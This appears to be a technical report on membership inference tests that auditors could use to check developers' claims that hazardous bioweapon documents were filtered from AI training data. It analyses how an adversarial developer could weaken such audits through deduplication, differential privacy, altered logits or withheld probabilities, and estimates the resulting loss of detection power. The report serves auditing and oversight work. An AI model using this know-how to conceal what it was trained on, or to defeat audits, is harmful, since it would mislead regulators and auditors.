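# Developer countermeasures against membership tests for hazardous training data

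## What membership tests look for in a model trained on hazardous documents

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular document was in a machine-learning model's training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The test works because training on a text tends to raise the probability that the model gives to that text. Researchers call a document from the training data a member and any other document a non-member. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where an early study showed that published statistics could reveal whether a specific genome was in the database used to compute them. Machine-learning researchers adopted it as a measure of privacy leaks, which is why they usually call the tests "attacks".

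An auditor can use the same test to check a developer's account of its training data. Some AI developers state that they removed hazardous documents, such as texts on building biological weapons, before training a model. If a developer did train on such documents, the model may carry statistical traces of them. Several techniques weaken those traces, and most are ordinary privacy or quality measures. This report calls any such technique a countermeasure, whether or not the developer adopted it to weaken the traces.

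### What developers filter, and what they claim

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict a very large body of text. Developers filter out hazardous documents at this stage because knowledge is hard to remove later. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, notes that it can be hard to make a finished model "unlearn" something without impairing its other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model (train it further) to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access.

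A model that never learned the hazardous material is harder to make dangerous through fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, and the filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. The protection may be weaker in protein models. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found filtering effective and selective for these models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

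The filter is often a classifier with a cut-off. Chen and colleagues had a small language model score every pretraining document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, removed the documents above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. Their experiment does not describe how any released Claude model was trained. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing yields 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of about a third of the margin over guessing. Some hazardous knowledge can remain after honest filtering, because some hazardous documents score below the threshold or because the model infers answers from legitimate science. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a good test score that the developer used the documents.

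Published claims vary widely in how much they commit the developer to. For gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The statement gives no figure for how much text the filters removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, so roughly half of their content stayed in.

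More recent statements are vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training" for public datasets but doesn't mention biology or weapons. The passage on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one sentence, and the only purpose it gives for filtering is to reduce personal information. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is about as brief on filtering, stating that its cleaning and filtering methods included "deduplication and classification".

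Makers of specialised biological models have been more exact. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

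What an outsider can test depends on how the developer words its claim. A membership test can provide direct evidence about the claim "This class of material is not in the data." If the developer says only "We ran a safety filter," it could have done so in good faith and still missed documents, so an auditor would have to get the developer to say which documents, or which kinds, the filter should have caught.

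Outsiders have reasons to check whether developers filtered their training data. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing model weights openly, which they cannot undo. Regulators may rely on filtering too. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering and cleaning of training data among the safety mitigations that can count as appropriate under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But developers keep their pretraining data private for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright claims, as Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune. She said "who knows if they do it" about filtering at the large companies in the magazine's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

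### Scoring a single document

The simplest membership score is the document's average log-likelihood. The tester feeds the document to the model, reads off the probability p that the model gave to each actual token in light of the tokens before it, takes logarithms and averages over the N tokens:

ℓ(x) = (1/N) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

Scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means that the model assigned the text a higher probability. Classifying every document above some score as a member is unreliable, because plain, formulaic prose scores high even if the model wasn't trained on it, and a dense technical protocol scores low even if it was.

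The usual correction uses a reference model, a similar model not trained on the suspect documents. The tester scores the document under both models and subtracts, which removes the predictability that both models share. The result is the logarithm, averaged per token, of what Wu and Cao describe as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the text under the suspect model divided by its probability under the reference model.

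Take four invented documents, two of them members.

| Document | Status | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, technical protocol | member | −3.0 | −3.4 | 0.4 |
| B, review article | member | −2.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| C, public leaflet | non-member | −1.6 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| D, conference paper | non-member | −2.9 | −2.9 | 0.0 |

On the suspect model's score alone, the leaflet (C) looks most like a member and the protocol (A) looks least like one, which is backwards. After the correction, A looks most like a member. A difference of 0.4 means that the suspect model gives each token of the protocol, on geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability that the reference model does.

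The tester still needs a threshold. If it is 0.3, only A exceeds it, so the test detects one of the two members and flags neither non-member. The true-positive rate, or power, is the share of members that the test detects, here 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here zero. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.05, the test detects both members but also flags the leaflet, so the true-positive rate rises to 100% and the false-positive rate to 50%.

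AUC (area under the curve) summarises the ranking without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table has four pairs of a member and a non-member. On the corrected score, the member scores higher in three of them (A scores above C and D, and B scores above D but below C), so the AUC is 0.75. On the raw score, the member scores higher in only one, so the AUC is 0.25. With so few documents, either figure could be due to chance.

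In a real audit, the tester doesn't know which of the suspect documents were in the training data. The tester therefore sets a threshold that only a small fixed share of known non-members exceed, then applies it to the suspect documents. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention of reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. This is more informative than AUC for an accusation against a developer, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including lax ones that no auditor would use. A test with a respectable AUC can detect almost no members at a strict threshold. A stricter threshold also requires more non-member documents to set. The paper does not report results at 0.1% for individual image classes because each had only 1,000 validation samples, so the threshold would depend on a single sample.

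Their study also considers auditors who look for material they may not lawfully hold, most notably child sexual abuse images, and who therefore cannot train reference models on anything similar. A reference classifier that was never trained on a class gives it almost no probability, so any confidence from the suspect model looks like evidence of membership, and false positives multiply. Those experiments used classifiers, but a similar problem plausibly arises in language-model audits. A reference model trained on little virology will assign a very low probability to a virology protocol. A suspect model trained on plenty of legitimate virology will assign a higher one, even if the protocol was not in its training data, and the difference will look like membership. The reference model's training data therefore has to exclude the suspect documents but cover the science around them.

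### Pooling a collection

Single-document tests on large language models often do little better than guessing. Dataset inference addresses this by pooling weak signals from many documents to decide whether a whole collection was in the training data.

The gain comes from averaging over many documents. Suppose that training raises the corrected score by 0.05 on average, while scores vary from document to document with a standard deviation of 0.3. For one document, the shift is too small to detect reliably, and the AUC is about 0.55. But a tester can compare the mean score of 1,000 suspect documents with the mean of 1,000 non-members. If the documents are independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.3 × √(2/1000), or about 0.013, so a shift of 0.05 is nearly four standard errors. With 100 documents on each side, it would be little more than one standard error, and the tester couldn't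 conclude anything.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure in *LLM Dataset Inference*. Their running example is a copyright dispute in which an author suspects that a company trained a model on a published book. A trusted third party, the arbiter, obtains the model's loss (the negative log-likelihood) on chosen texts and runs the test.

1. The author supplies a suspect set, the passages that the company may have used, and a held-out set of the same kind that it cannot have used, such as unpublished drafts of the same chapters. The arbiter splits each set into halves, A and B.
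2. On the A halves the arbiter computes many membership scores for every passage. Maini and colleagues used 52. Some compare the suspect model with a reference model, some look only at the least probable tokens, some measure how far the score falls after small changes such as typos, and some set the model's surprise against how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.
3. Still on the A halves, a linear regression learns which scores separate the suspect passages (labelled 0) from the held-out ones (labelled 1). The useful scores differ from one kind of text to another, so the procedure does not fix them in advance.
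4. The arbiter applies the learned weights to the B halves, which the regression has not seen, and obtains one number per passage. A t-test then asks whether the suspect passages have a lower mean than the held-out passages, by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that the company did not train on the suspect set.

The text is split into halves because a regression on 52 scores will always find some combination that separates two sets of text, and only a test on fresh passages can show whether the separation is real. Because one split might be lucky, Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure over ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). This rule is conservative, because ten p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.096, just under their significance threshold of 0.1. On the Pythia models, whose training data is public, the procedure identified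 the training text in all 20 subsets they tried and gave no false positives when they compared two sets of held-out text.

A test that compares a suspect set with a held-out set is reliable only if the held-out set has stayed private and comes from the same distribution, so that the two sets differ only in possible membership. Maini and colleagues demonstrated the effect of a mismatch by comparing two sets of Wikipedia text, one that the Pythia models had certainly not trained on and one written after 2023. A well-known single-document test still scored an AUC of 0.7, falsely indicating membership because the two sets differed in date.

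Novelists have unpublished drafts. For hazardous documents, the novelist's counterpart would be whoever holds both the suspect collection and unpublished material of the same kind, perhaps a government laboratory. It is far from obvious that such a holder exists for every collection an auditor might care about.

### A developer who knows the test

The suspected company in the copyright story trained its model without considering the arbiter, and the worst that Maini and colleagues expect of it is a refusal to let anyone query the model. An audit of a filtering claim must also allow for an adversarial developer, one that knows how the test works, controls both the training and the interface through which the auditor queries the model, and wants to keep the capability that the documents give.

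The developer can easily learn how the test works, because researchers publish the methods and often the code. It also controls the interface, so the log-likelihoods that the auditor analyses may come from the developer's own servers. Unlike a developer that quietly deletes the documents and so makes its claim true, this one wants to keep the capability. That limits its options, because a technique that stopped the model from learning anything from the documents would defeat the purpose of using them. But the test measures how strongly the model favours the exact wording of a text, whereas the danger lies in the content, and a model can learn the content without retaining much of the wording. The test's value against this developer therefore depends largely on how far a given technique lets the model do that.

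Five countermeasures matter for the audit. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text from the training data, so the model is trained on each passage fewer times. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit, stated by the parameters epsilon and delta, on how much any one training record can change the finished model. Modified training losses change the quantity that training minimises so that the model fits the exact wording of its training text less closely. The developer can also alter the model's outputs before the auditor sees them, for instance its logits (the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities). Finally, the developer can withhold token probabilities and return only text, so the auditor cannot read off a log-likelihood.

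Honest developers use the same techniques. Maini and colleagues give the usual reasons for deduplicating: more efficient training, better performance and less leakage of private text. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 both mention deduplication as a routine step. Differential privacy exists to protect the people whose records are in the data, and many commercial interfaces show users little of a model's inner workings. An auditor who finds one of these measures cannot infer that the developer meant to hide anything, but does have to ask how much power the test still has.

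## Estimating how much evidence an ordinary training run leaves

A membership test can fail even if the model's developer used no countermeasure. Before blaming a weak result on deduplication or differential privacy, an auditor needs to know what the same test finds after ordinary training, on documents that the model certainly saw. Auditors cannot get this baseline from commercial models, because the developers keep their training data private. The most careful measurement so far comes from a small open model whose researchers chose by coin flip which documents went into the training data.

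### A training run with a twin

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) built the model and has published its training data, code and many checkpoints (copies saved during training). AI2 trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. During mid-training, the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text can move the model's parameters, falls steadily to zero.

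The experiment depends on the random seed, a number that fixes the order in which the training program reads the data. Banaei and colleagues used AI2's seed to reconstruct the exact sequence of 12.2 million chunks of text in the mid-training stage. Starting from AI2's checkpoint, they trained the model on the same sequence but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with their own documents. The model that AI2 released from that seed is close to the ideal reference model, because it differs from the tested model in little besides the inserted documents.

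They chose and compared the documents as follows.

1. They collected candidates, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. They grouped these by source and length, sorted each group by how hard the starting checkpoint found the text to predict, and paired neighbours. This gave 7,814 pairs.
2. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document went into the training data and which stayed out.
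3. After training, they computed each document's gain, which is its average log-likelihood per token under the new model minus the same figure under the twin.
4. They subtracted the held-out document's gain from the inserted document's gain and averaged the result over all pairs.

The coin flip decides which documents are inserted and which are held out, so the two groups differ systematically only in membership. This rules out the date mismatch that misled a test on Wikipedia text in the experiment by Maini and colleagues.

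The main results come from 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents in which the inserted document appeared once in training. To check that the documents were new to the model, the researchers searched all the pretraining and mid-training data for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more. Shorter or paraphrased overlaps may remain. The researchers used the other pairs for side experiments, including one on repeated documents, in which the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

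### What one exposure shows about one document

A single exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token relative to its partner. The model therefore gave each token roughly 2.2% more probability on average (e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022). The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real.

It is also small compared with the variation between documents. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than their mean. With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767. Using one threshold for all kinds of document, the test detected 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%.

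Those rates make it risky to accuse a developer over a single document. If 5% of the suspected documents were members, only 17% of the flagged documents would be members. If half of the suspected documents were members, 79% of the flagged ones would be.

Detection rates varied widely by type of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts at a 1% false-positive rate but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average effect was nearly the same for both (0.0251 and 0.0232 nats per token), but the papers' scores varied more. Texts on building biological weapons are probably closer to arXiv papers than to short, formulaic forum posts, so an auditor should plan for the lower detection rate.

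Without a reference model, every score had an AUC within 0.07 of guessing (0.5). The plain average log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.519, and the best score reached 0.566. These scores mostly rank documents by how predictable they are, and the pairing had removed differences in predictability.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more evidence without a reference model. In *OLMo-Detect*, they ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. They had matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on quality and date. A simple classifier given only the words, without access to the model, could not tell the two groups apart. But they had not matched the documents on difficulty, as Banaei and colleagues point out, and curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other text, raised the average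 considerably. On pretraining data alone, the best reference-free score averaged 0.59. An auditor without a reference model should expect single-document results in this range even when the developer has hidden nothing.

### How many documents a collection test needs

A short calculation gives the number of documents a pooled test needs. Suppose an auditor has n pairs, each containing a suspect document and a comparable known non-member, and takes the difference between the two reference-corrected scores in each pair. The standardized effect, d, is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation.

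The average of n differences has a standard error equal to the standard deviation divided by √n. Dividing the average by its standard error gives a test statistic that centres on zero if the model never saw the suspect documents, and on d√n if it did. A one-sided test at the 5% level reports membership when the statistic exceeds 1.645, which happens by chance 5% of the time. For the statistic to exceed 1.645 in 80% of cases when the documents really are members, its centre must lie 0.842 above that threshold. So d√n must equal 1.645 + 0.842, which gives

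n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 6.19 / d²

With the twin as reference, d is 0.0221 / 0.0309, or about 0.71. Its square is 0.504, and 6.19 / 0.504 is 12.3, so the auditor needs 13 pairs. The formula assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is doubtful for so few pairs. Banaei and colleagues therefore checked the result by repeatedly drawing 13 of their own pairs at random, and the test succeeded in 81% of the draws.

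They repeated the comparison with two references that an outsider might plausibly have. One was a retrained reference, a model that AI2 had trained on the same data in a different random order. The other was the published checkpoint from just before mid-training.

| Reference | AUC for one document | Detected at 1% false positives | d | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-seed twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 0.71 | 13 |
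| Retrained reference | 0.745 | 3.7% | 0.68 | 14 |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 0.27 | 87 |
| None (average log-likelihood) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – | – |

The formula gives 85 pairs for the published checkpoint if d is exactly 0.27. The study's figure of 87 reflects the unrounded value.

Using a different random order barely weakens the auditor's test. The published checkpoint does much worse because it was trained on none of the mid-training data. Its difference from the final model therefore includes everything else the model learned in that stage, and the effect of that learning varies from document to document.

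An auditor can also use the formula in reverse to judge a weak result. With 30 good pairs and only the published checkpoint, the statistic centres on 0.27 × √30, or about 1.48, which is below the threshold of 1.645. Even if the developer used the collection and took no countermeasures, the test would detect it only about 43% of the time, so the auditor could conclude very little about the developer from a negative result. With the retrained reference and the same 30 pairs, the test would detect the collection about 98% of the time, and a negative result would call for an explanation.

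Because n is inversely proportional to the square of d, a countermeasure that halves d quadruples the number of pairs needed. With the retrained reference, the requirement would rise from 14 pairs to 54. The requirement also varies by document type, and for arXiv papers alone, where d was 0.61 with the twin, the same formula gives 17 pairs.

### Documents the model never saw

Thirteen pairs are enough only if the non-members are a fair comparison. Banaei and colleagues found that documents they had not inserted were also more likely under the new model than under the twin. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the membership effect of 0.0232 for arXiv papers, while held-out Stack Exchange posts gained only 0.0066. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the model had probably become better at predicting arXiv papers in general, though small technical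 differences between the two runs may have contributed.

This shift largely cancels within a pair because both documents come from the same source, but it does not cancel across sources. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with non-members from Stack Exchange, the test wrongly reported membership in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would not have helped, because the error is the same in every document and does not average out.

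In the same way, training on legitimate virology could make an unseen weapons protocol look like a member, even to an auditor with a nearly ideal reference model. The non-members therefore have to come from the same specialism as the suspect documents, and be about as technical and written in the same format. (Near-copies of a suspect document raise a further problem, because people can reasonably disagree about whether they count as the document itself.)

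Differences in text format can strongly affect the result. In one side experiment, the researchers inserted papers as text derived from LaTeX, the typesetting language of many scientific papers, and compared them with held-out papers as text extracted from PDF files. The twin, which was trained on neither group, distinguished them with an AUC of 0.84.

### Forgetting and post-training

A developer may have used a suspect document long before training ended, and will nearly always have trained the model further before release. Banaei and colleagues measured how both affect the evidence that the document was used.

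To measure forgetting, they scored every document with checkpoints saved throughout mid-training, which lasted 23,852 updates. The effect was zero until the model reached the document, then jumped, then decayed. Averaged over documents, 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true losses were probably greater, because the first checkpoint came on average about 500 updates after the exposure and so missed the peak.

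Yet in the final model, documents seen early in training were about as detectable as those seen late, because two trends almost cancelled. The learning rate was high when the model saw the early documents, so they left a larger initial trace (a peak of 0.0843 nats per token, against 0.0217 for the latest ones). But only 21% of that trace survived, against 82% for the latest documents, so about 0.018 nats per token remained in both cases. This balance depends on the run's learning-rate schedule, and an auditor who knows only the final model cannot assume that another developer's schedule produces it.

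Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers applied AI2's full published post-training recipe to both the new model and the twin, and it removed less of the evidence than one might expect.

- After fine-tuning on example answers, 70% of the average effect remained.
- After training on people's or models' preferences between answers, the figure was back up to 90%.
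- After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it was 89%.

The test weakened more than the average effect did, because the scores became more scattered. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 and d from 0.71 to 0.55, so the formula requires 21 pairs instead of 13. Stack Exchange posts lost most of their advantage, with their AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745. Full arXiv papers, at 0.737, were no harder to detect than before, which is mildly encouraging for an auditor interested in technical documents.

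The 89% figure comes from comparing two models with identical post-training. An auditor's reference model will not have had the developer's private post-training, and this mismatch would add noise that the experiment did not measure.

### A much stronger test on one document

Single-document tests may do badly only because one reference model is too few. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each.

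They used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). For each target model, the tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so that each document is in the training data of about half of them. The tester fits one bell curve to the document's loss under the models that trained on it and another to its loss under the models that did not. The score is the height of the first curve at the target model's loss, divided by the height of the second at the same point. The two curves show the tester how much training on a document changes its loss, which the tester could not learn from a single reference model.

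Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in ordinary conditions. These were one pass through the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research found to make the best use of a computing budget. The AUC followed no clear pattern by model size, ranging from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The researchers got above 0.7 only by departing from ordinary conditions, for example by training for several passes.

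Verdicts on individual documents were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues tested the same documents on 64 target models trained on them. The chance of correctly calling a document a member averaged 0.543, with a typical standard deviation of 0.143 across target models. For many documents, the verdict therefore depends on chance differences between training runs.

They also checked whether the model could recite the detectable documents. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores, 713 had been in the training data. The easiest of these 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor's failure to extract a suspect text by prompting is therefore little evidence that the model didn't train on it.

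A single twin did better than 128 reference models, but it shared all but 0.2% of the tested model's mid-training text, whereas the LiRA references shared only about half of theirs. The documents in the OLMo 2 experiment also appeared in the last 50 billion tokens of a very long run, and the short forum posts among them were unusually easy to detect. For full arXiv papers alone, the twin's AUC was 0.718, not far above the best LiRA result. Both experiments gave the tester advantages that no real auditor will have, but in neither could the test reliably determine whether a particular document was in the training data.

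LiRA has another drawback when the suspect documents are hazardous. About half of its reference models have to be trained on those documents, so an auditor would have to train dozens of models on texts about biological weapons. A version that uses only models trained without the documents avoids this, but it can't estimate the first bell curve, which describes models trained on them.

### What limits extrapolation to frontier models

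Frontier models are far larger than OLMo 2 1B and train on far more text, and these two differences have opposite effects on memorization. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted randomly chosen texts into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The larger models memorized a text from fewer copies, but models trained on more tokens memorized a text less strongly from the same number of copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, reference-free tests on texts inserted once had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved from 1 to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off at 32 billion. Neither result shows which effect would be stronger in a model many times larger than these.

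*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. It then tries to derive a general law by fitting a curve that relates the success of a simple loss-based test to the ratio between that capacity and the amount of training data. The curve predicts that at 100 or more tokens per parameter, the test does no better than guessing on an average document. Many modern models are well past that point. One example in the paper has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The paper checks the curve on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, where its predictions were mostly close.

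The law is about a test without a reference. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the plain log-likelihood score was almost useless on OLMo 2 1B, as the law predicts for a model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. Comparison with the twin still showed a clear effect in the same documents. The law is therefore a good reason to distrust reference-free tests on frontier models, but it does not show that those models carry no evidence.

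When the model saw the document may matter more than the model's size. Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents during mid-training, which accounts for little more than 1% of the tokens that OLMo 2 1B saw. A developer's hazardous documents might well have appeared in the 4-trillion-token stage before it, which the researchers lacked the resources to repeat.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) offers indirect evidence about that earlier stage. The study counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six classic novels in the pretraining data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. It then tested whether the family with more copies of a sentence in its data also predicted that sentence more easily, comparing sentences only within the same novel. The effect was in the expected direction but very weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.08 for models with around 7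 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relation. It was no stronger at around 13 billion, though the larger models ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have hidden some growth. Sentences of 10 to 16 words carry much less evidence than whole papers, so this figure can't be converted into a number of pairs, but it suggests that an auditor should not expect the OLMo 2 effect from text scattered through a full pretraining run.

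The most serious limit is the reference model. Even the retrained reference in the OLMo 2 experiment used AI2's exact published data mixture, and an outsider working from only a description of the mixture would do worse. For a closed frontier model, there is usually no mixture to copy and no checkpoint from before the suspect documents. The auditor would probably have to use another company's model as the reference, with different training data, a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and different post-training. None of these studies measured how many pairs an auditor would need with such a reference. It would likely be a poorer match than the published checkpoint, so 87 pairs should be treated as an optimistic estimate.

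## Checking for deduplication

The OLMo 2 baseline covers documents that appeared once in training. Hazardous documents may well appear more often, because a scientific paper can be online as a preprint, a journal version and several reposted copies. Each copy in the training data strengthens the trace the paper leaves in the model, and deduplication removes the extra copies.

### How developers find repeated text

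The simplest method is hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and identical texts get the same fingerprint. A program can keep the first copy of a text and drop any later text whose fingerprint it has already recorded. The makers of C4, a large public collection of web pages, hashed every paragraph, while those of RealNews, a collection of news articles, hashed only the first 100 characters of each article.

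Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that both collections still contained a lot of repetition. One 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times in C4, presumably inside paragraphs that otherwise differed. Hashing also misses pages that differ only in a date or a place name, because changing a single character changes the hash.

Lee and colleagues used two methods that catch more duplicates. One uses a suffix array to find passages repeated word for word, wherever they occur.

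1. The program joins all the documents into one long sequence.
2. It takes every suffix (the text from a given position to the end) and sorts the suffixes alphabetically. The suffix array is the list of their starting positions in that order.
3. It compares neighbours in the list. If a passage occurs twice, the two suffixes that begin with it end up side by side.
4. Where neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

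For example, the sorted suffixes of "banana" are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. Sorting means the program doesn't have to compare every document with every other.

The other method, MinHash, finds whole documents that are nearly the same.

1. The program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words.
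2. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together (the Jaccard index). If each has 100 runs and they share 80, the index is 80/120, or 0.67.
3. Calculating this for every pair would take too long, so the program hashes the runs and keeps only the smallest values as the document's signature. Similar documents tend to have the same smallest values, so their signatures give an estimate of the index.
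4. The program checks the likely matches more carefully, groups them into clusters and keeps one document from each.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that there is no agreed definition of a duplicate. The word can mean an exact copy, a copy with a different header or footer, or an original text that contains widely repeated boilerplate. MinHash flagged 3% of the documents in C4, 14% in RealNews and 0.4% in a Wikipedia collection. Most clusters of flagged documents in C4 were pairs, but one had 250,933 members.

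### What repetition does to a model

Each time a model trains on a text, its parameters shift towards predicting that text, and the shifts add up. As a result, models can reproduce their training data, an effect Lee and colleagues measured. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each of two deduplicated versions. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the training data, this share was 1.9% for the original C4, 0.19% after MinHash deduplication and 0.14% after suffix-array deduplication. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original one, and sometimes better.

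*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reported that existing membership tests did little better than chance at recognising training passages that had occurred only once. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data was regenerated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model trained on deduplicated C4 emitted about one-twentieth as much training text as a model trained on the original dataset.

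Deduplication weakened some of the membership tests much more than others. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68 for a test that compares a text with its lower-case version, and from 0.76 to 0.67 for one that uses the text's compressibility, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for one that uses a reference model. This last result may not carry over to an auditor's work, because the tests were run on text that the models had generated. The training passages in those samples were ones that the model could still reproduce after deduplication, presumably the best memorized. An auditor starts with a suspect document, which the model may never reproduce.

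### From eight copies to one

The OLMo 2 experiment measured how repetition affected the auditor's own test. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32, and showed no clear sign of levelling off.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | d | Detected at 1% false positives | Pairs for 80% power |
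|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% | 17 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% | 3 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% | 2 |

The last column applies the sample-size formula from the OLMo 2 baseline to each value of d, and its smallest entries are only rough.

Proportional growth in log-likelihood is compatible with the thousandfold increase in regeneration that Kandpal and colleagues found, because the gain applies to every token and adds up over a passage. For a passage of 50 tokens, going from one copy to eight adds (0.1593 − 0.0232) × 50, or about 6.8 nats, which makes the whole passage about 900 times as probable.

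As the number of copies rises, detection improves more slowly than the average effect grows, because the scores also become more scattered. From one copy to eight, the average effect grows nearly sevenfold, but d grows less than fourfold.

The detection rates for repeated documents are imprecise because each of those rows uses only about 100 pairs, compared with 1,982 in the single-copy row. At eight copies, the threshold depended only on the highest-scoring held-out paper. With 100 non-members, a threshold set this way has about a one-in-eight chance of having a true false-positive rate above 2%. Most papers were therefore detectable at eight copies, but the exact rate could be quite different from the reported 79%.

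The general pattern also appears in models trained from scratch. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, invented biographies and exam questions into the training data different numbers of times. Membership tests improved consistently with the number of copies, up to 256, the highest number they report.

If a developer's raw data contained eight copies of every paper in a suspect collection and deduplication left one of each, the share of papers that the auditor could detect individually would fall from 79% to 6%. If 5% of the suspect papers were members, the share of flagged papers that were members would fall from 81% to less than a quarter, so the auditor could no longer make a credible accusation about any one paper.

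The test on the whole collection would still work, but it would need about 17 matched pairs instead of two. With 100 pairs, the test statistic would centre on 6.1 instead of 22.1, still far above the threshold of 1.645. Deduplication therefore weakens claims about single documents far more than claims about collections.

These figures assume comparable non-members and the same-seed twin as reference. With the published checkpoint as reference instead, documents seen once required 87 pairs. A drop from eight copies to one is also a severe case. If a typical cluster of duplicates has two copies, as in C4, deduplication would lower the detection rate from 14% to 6% and raise the number of pairs required from 8 to 17.

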